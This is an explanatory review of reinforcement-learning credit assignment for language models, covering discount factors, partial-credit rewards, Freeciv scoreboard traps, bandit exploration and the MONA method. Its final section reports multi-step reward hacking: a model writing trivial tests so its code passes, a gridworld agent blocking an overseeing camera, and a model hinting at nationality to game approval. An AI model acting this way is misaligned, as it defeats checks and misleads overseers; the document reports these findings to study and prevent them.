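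A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

When γ = 1, a reward at the end of an answer has weight λᵏ for a token k steps earlier. With the common default of λ = 0.95, that weight is about 0.006 at 100 tokens and about 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000 tokens.

Unlike discounting, the fading caused by a low λ does harm only when the value estimates V are wrong, so the result is a learning failure. If V were exact, a token that made a correct answer more likely would raise V at once, and δ_t would credit it at any λ. The estimates are often wrong early in training, and when they also learn from targets with λ = 0.95, the final reward takes many rounds of bootstrapping to reach the first tokens.

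In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They trained Qwen2.5 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under ordinary PPO, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell, although the program that checked the answers was unlikely to favour short ones.

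The researchers blame both the fading reward and the way training starts. Designers often initialise the value network from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and gives unfinished ones low scores. The estimated value therefore rises as an answer nears completion, so every token appears to improve it. Early tokens get the largest advantages because more of these increases follow them, and this pushes the model towards shorter answers.

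Yuan and colleagues first trained only the value network, using answers from a fixed policy. They then used λ = 1 for the value targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages, where noise is more harmful. The table shows accuracy on AIME with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 0.95 throughout | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| Pretrained values, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
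| Pretrained values, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| Pretrained values, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
| Pretrained values, policy λ = 1 | 29.4% |

The combined method works, but the evidence for each part is weaker. A run described as lacking the separate λ values also scored 29.4% and matches the last row on two other measures, so it probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, the run shows the harm from noisy policy updates, but not how much λ = 0.95 harms the value network once that network has a good start.

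### Long tasks and partial credit

GRPO uses no value network and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so credit doesn't fade for early tokens. But this means it doesn't distinguish useful steps from useless ones, and a group of attempts that all fail still provides no learning signal.

Learning from a single reward at the end of a task quickly gets harder as the task grows. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a task with n sub-problems, each solved with probability p once the agent reaches it. With one reward at the end, the policy update's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to p^(n/2). At p = 0.5, going from ten sub-problems to twenty divides the ratio by 32, so the agent needs about a thousand times as many attempts to average out the noise.

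Rewarding partial progress helps, but it reintroduces early rewards. An agent that collects many intermediate results but never finishes can outscore one that reaches the answer by another route. Fu and colleagues prevent this by giving full credit for any intermediate result that the agent has made unnecessary, so reaching the answer by any route earns the maximum score.

They prove that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, provided some policy reaches the goal with certainty. Without that condition, a trap is still possible. Suppose a task offers ten points for progress, including finding the answer. A bold plan finds the answer and earns all ten points 20% of the time, and otherwise earns none. A cautious plan always earns nine points but never finds the answer. The cautious plan averages 9 points and the bold one 2, so training favours a plan that never succeeds. This is an objective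 failure that occurs even without discounting (γ = 1).

On synthetic tasks, models trained only on the final reward needed exponentially more attempts as the number of sub-problems grew. On mathematics problems the model almost never solved, training on the final reward alone produced no progress, while partial credit raised the success rate when the model could use more tokens at test time.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied partial credit to AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks across simulated apps. Automatic checks test each task, such as whether an alarm is set for the requested time. The researchers ran these checks after every turn and gave the turn a reward equal to half the change in the fraction of checks passed.

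At 4 billion parameters, the agent completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 66.3% for GRPO. GRPO completed 65.4% when its reward also included the final fraction of checks passed, without crediting particular turns. The gain therefore came from rewarding progress on the turn where it happened. At 35 billion parameters, the agent beat the best method using only final rewards by just 0.2 points on these tasks.

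Ma and colleagues also found that discounting shortened the agents' attempts and led them to solve fewer hard tasks, and that γ = 1 worked better at all three model sizes. At the largest size, GiGPO, another method with the same progress rewards but a default γ of 0.95, completed 57.0% of tasks, compared with 75.0% for GRPO. The researchers attribute this gap to the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, a reward 30 turns away is discounted to 21% of its value, so an objective failure is plausible, though nobody has calculated the optimal policy.

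However, discounting helped in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines evidence from several attempts into one graph and passes values back along it. Over three seeds, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged a 96.1% success rate with a discount factor of 0.98 and 93.4% without discounting. A factor of 0.95 also did better than no discounting. Preferring short routes may do little harm in household chores and help to stop the agent wandering, whereas a hard AppWorld task may need many turns of looking things up. The two methods also use the discount differently, so a good value for one may not be good for the other.

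### Scoreboard traps in Freeciv

Many strategy games show a running score, which is a convenient source of frequent rewards. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) measured how often that score is misleading. They define a *scoreboard trap* as a pair of positions in which the one with the higher current score leads to the worse final outcome. To find the outcomes, they had game-playing programs continue from each position many times. They left out pairs whose outcomes were too close to tell apart.

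| Game | Visible score | Pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race home | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of pieces | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 18% |
| Freeciv | Score on the scoreboard | 26% |
| 2048 | Running score | 31% |
| Go, 9×9 board | Area held | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

The rates depend on which players continue the game from each position. Most of the programs were deliberately weak or partly random, and stronger players might get different results from the same positions.

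Liu and colleagues focused on Freeciv, an open-source game in which players found cities, research technologies and fight one another. Spending on growth can leave players behind for dozens of turns before it gives them an advantage. The trap rate fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last tenth.

Most of these pairs come from different games, so a lucky start could explain some of them. Among pairs from games that began from the same saved position, at the same turn, 18–23% were still traps up to turn 69, and 7–10% after that. These pairs are closer to a reward trap because they differ in what the agent did.

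Language models did badly at spotting the traps. Liu and colleagues gave six models descriptions of two positions and asked which would end better. The models were right on 26–34% of trap pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and on 77–82% of ordinary pairs. A warning that visible scores can mislead raised the five frontier models' accuracy on trap pairs to only 32–38%.

We would expect any judge that gives the score a lot of weight to do worse than chance on traps, so overall accuracy is a more informative comparison. If 26% of pairs are traps, the best of the six, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 74% for always choosing the higher score.

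The models' errors varied in direction. In Othello, where an early lead in discs is often bad, GPT-5.6 Sol got 81% of trap pairs right but only 49% of ordinary ones.

### A judge trained on how games ended

Liu and colleagues then trained their own 7-billion-parameter judge model on 10,800 pairs labelled with the games' outcomes. It correctly ranked 77.5% of unseen trap pairs and 88% of ordinary pairs, or about 85% overall at the same trap rate.

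The judge's accuracy on traps depended on its training labels. On a smaller set of pairs, a judge trained on real outcomes got 61% of traps right, while an otherwise identical judge trained on labels from GPT-5.6 Sol got 39%. Under game rules that were not in its training data, the full judge's accuracy on traps dropped to 59%, and its lead over the best frontier model was too small to be statistically clear.

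To produce a reward, the judge compares the current position with four reference positions whose final scores are known. Its average probability of preferring the current position determines where the predicted final score, Φ, falls among the reference scores. If those scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the average probability is 0.5, Φ is 25. The researchers update the reference positions as the agent improves.

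The advantage of a decision at step t is then

A_t = Σ λᵏ⁻ᵗ [Φ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)] + λᵀ⁻ᵗ [R − Φ(s_T)]

where the sum runs from k = t to T − 1, R is the real final score and γ is 1. At λ = 1, all the intermediate predictions cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and leave R − Φ(s_t). Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.9, so a rise in the prediction right after a decision counts fully and one ten decisions later counts about 35%. The fading that hurt PPO on long answers is useful here, as long as the predictions are good. An investment that lowers the current score but raises the predicted final score earns credit immediately.

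The agent was a separate model with 8 billion parameters. It trained in four phases, first on the last 20 turns of a 120-turn game, then on the last 40, the last 80 and finally the whole game. The table shows the improvement in final score during each phase, averaged over three seeds.

| Reward | Last 20 turns | Last 40 | Last 80 | All 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 |
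| Scoreboard | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 |
| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 |
| Scoreboard, then judge | – | – | – | 5.21 |
| Final score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.15 |

The judge helped most in the 80-turn phase, which starts at turn 40, when traps are still common. Its gain there was 77% larger than the gain from the final score alone, and the scoreboard reward barely helped.

Over the full game the judge did poorly by itself because it can't yet tell early positions apart. In turns 10–29, the rank correlation between its predictions and the final score was only about 0.1, compared with 0.35 for the scoreboard. From turn 30 it rose above 0.4. The hybrid rewards therefore give the judge a weight at turn u of

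w(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u−35)/5))

which is 5% at turn 20, 50% at turn 35 and 95% at turn 50. Reversing the order, with the judge first and the final score afterwards, reduced the gain to 1.76.

The scoreboard correlated more strongly with the final score than the judge did in every part of the game. The judge is useful for what it adds to the scoreboard, and it added the most in the 80-turn phase.

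These gains didn't produce a clearly better player. After all four phases, the agent trained on the final score alone averaged 23.2 points, the scoreboard agent 23.3, the better hybrid 23.4, and the agent trained with the judge alone 21.3. The hybrids continued from agents trained with the judge, while agents trained on the other two rewards continued from their own earlier versions, so a larger gain in the last phase didn't guarantee a higher final score. The study provides strong evidence that current scores mislead both models and training in the middle of the game, but only weak evidence that the judge produces a better full-game agent.

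### Do language models explore too little?

A *multi-armed bandit* separates the problem of exploration from the problem of delayed reward. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and each gives a random reward immediately. Its choice doesn't affect later options or their rewards, so the agent can fail only by settling on a decent arm before it has found the best one. A standard solution, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, with larger bonuses for arms tried less often, and picks the arm with the highest total.

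*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on bandit problems. With ten arms and 50 choices, the smallest model tried only 40% of the arms on average and the two larger ones 65%. Almost all of this exploration happened in the first ten choices. When the models had to choose without writing out their reasoning, they tried about 25% of the arms.

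The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action earned low rewards. The largest model mostly did not do this and favoured the best action it had tried so far.

When Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to carry out UCB step by step, 87% of its calculations identified the right arm. But after a correct calculation, the model chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best arm among those it had already tried.

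Reinforcement learning on the bandits' rewards raised the smallest model's coverage of the arms by 12 percentage points after 30,000 updates, though coverage fell at first. An extra reward of 1 for each untried arm raised coverage from about 50% to 70%. Making the agent try every arm once at the start worked best and brought the largest model close to UCB, which showed that the models could use the information well once they had it.

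In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion about training. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits lasting 50 steps, then tested them for 300 steps. The table shows results for the larger model. The last column is the share of 64 test runs in which the agent never chose the best arm again after step 150.

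| Agent | Average reward | Chose the arm with the best average so far | Abandoned the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 65% | 0% |
| Trained on the bandit's rewards | 1.01 | 92% | 4.7% |
| Trained by reward to copy UCB | 1.05 | 97% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 95% | 4.7% |
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 98% | 25% |

Training raised the average reward but also produced runs in which the model permanently stopped choosing the best arm. The 9.4% figure is six runs and the 4.7% figure is three, so the difference between UCB and its imitator could easily be due to chance. However, the model had no such runs before training.

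The imitator's written reasoning suggests how this happens. UCB's bonus for an arm tried N times by step t is C√(ln t / N), which keeps growing while the arm goes unused. The model instead used C√(ln(N+1) / N), which stays fixed until the arm is tried again. With C = 0.5, an arm tried once has a UCB bonus of 0.76 at step 10 and 1.19 at step 300. The model's bonus stays at 0.42, so one unlucky result can rule an arm out permanently, which is the hot stove effect again.

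Chen and colleagues explain that late in a run, UCB nearly always picks the arm with the best average. Rewarding agreement with UCB then mostly rewards greedy choices, and the few exploratory choices have little influence on training.

The two studies conflict less than one would expect from their titles. Schmied and colleagues measured how many arms an agent tries at least once, while Chen and colleagues measured how soon it commits to an arm and whether it returns to others. Training can make an agent try more arms and still commit earlier. The models also behaved differently before training. The small Gemma model ignored most of the arms, so almost any improvement required trying more of them. The Qwen model had only five arms, already spread its choices widely, and could earn more by exploiting what it had found.

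Both results come from small models released in 2024, but entropy collapse during training could cause similar behavior in larger ones. Neither study tests a reward trap directly, because a bandit task has no later reward that requires several correct steps.

### Discounting to shorten reasoning

Designers sometimes want an agent to prefer quicker rewards, for instance because long reasoning uses a lot of computing time. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the reward for correctness by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, but does not discount the reward for correct formatting.

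The method is safe only if γ is above the Blackwell discount factor for the policies the model can represent. The paper proves that when γ is above this threshold, the optimal policies are the most accurate ones and, among those, the ones that need the fewest steps when they succeed. A quick guess can become optimal if γ is below the threshold.

For example, suppose a model can answer in 200 tokens with 90% accuracy or in 400 tokens with 95%. The longer answer is better when

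0.95γ²⁰⁰ > 0.90, or γ > 0.99973

At γ = 0.999, training would favour the less accurate answer. An apparently tiny discount can thus create a reward trap.

The researchers searched for the strongest discounting that didn't lower accuracy during training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B's answers shrank from 218 tokens to 170 with accuracy unchanged at 91.1%. On the harder MATH problems, they shrank from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy fell from 64.8% to 64.6%. On olympiad problems, Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 1,060 tokens to 708, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points. In a separate test on GSM8K, lower discount factors kept shortening the answers but could reduce accuracy.

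### Short horizons as a safety measure

A larger later reward is worth pursuing only if it reflects what people want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address the opposite case, *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent learns a plan of several steps that earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject. Their remedy, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the agent on each step's immediate reward alone, which is equivalent to γ = 0. An overseer provides the foresight by adding to that reward when a step seems likely to be useful later.

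In the two-branch example, an agent trained this way would go left for the reward of 1 unless the overseer's approval for the first step to the right exceeded 1. It can still pursue distant goals, but only along routes the overseer recognises as promising.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward in the first step for writing valid and correct tests, and in the second for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second reward easy to get. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA on the same reward signals had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

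The researchers used a gridworld to vary the agent's horizon. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole for a reward of 1, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and collect 2. With good approval, an agent with a horizon of one step did the intended task, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

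The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In a third test, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them. When approval was based on scoring the decision made by a fixed copy of the model, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as code that looks up the expected answers. It also gives up good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They considered the loss of such plans too great for the systems of early 2025 and proposed the method for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.
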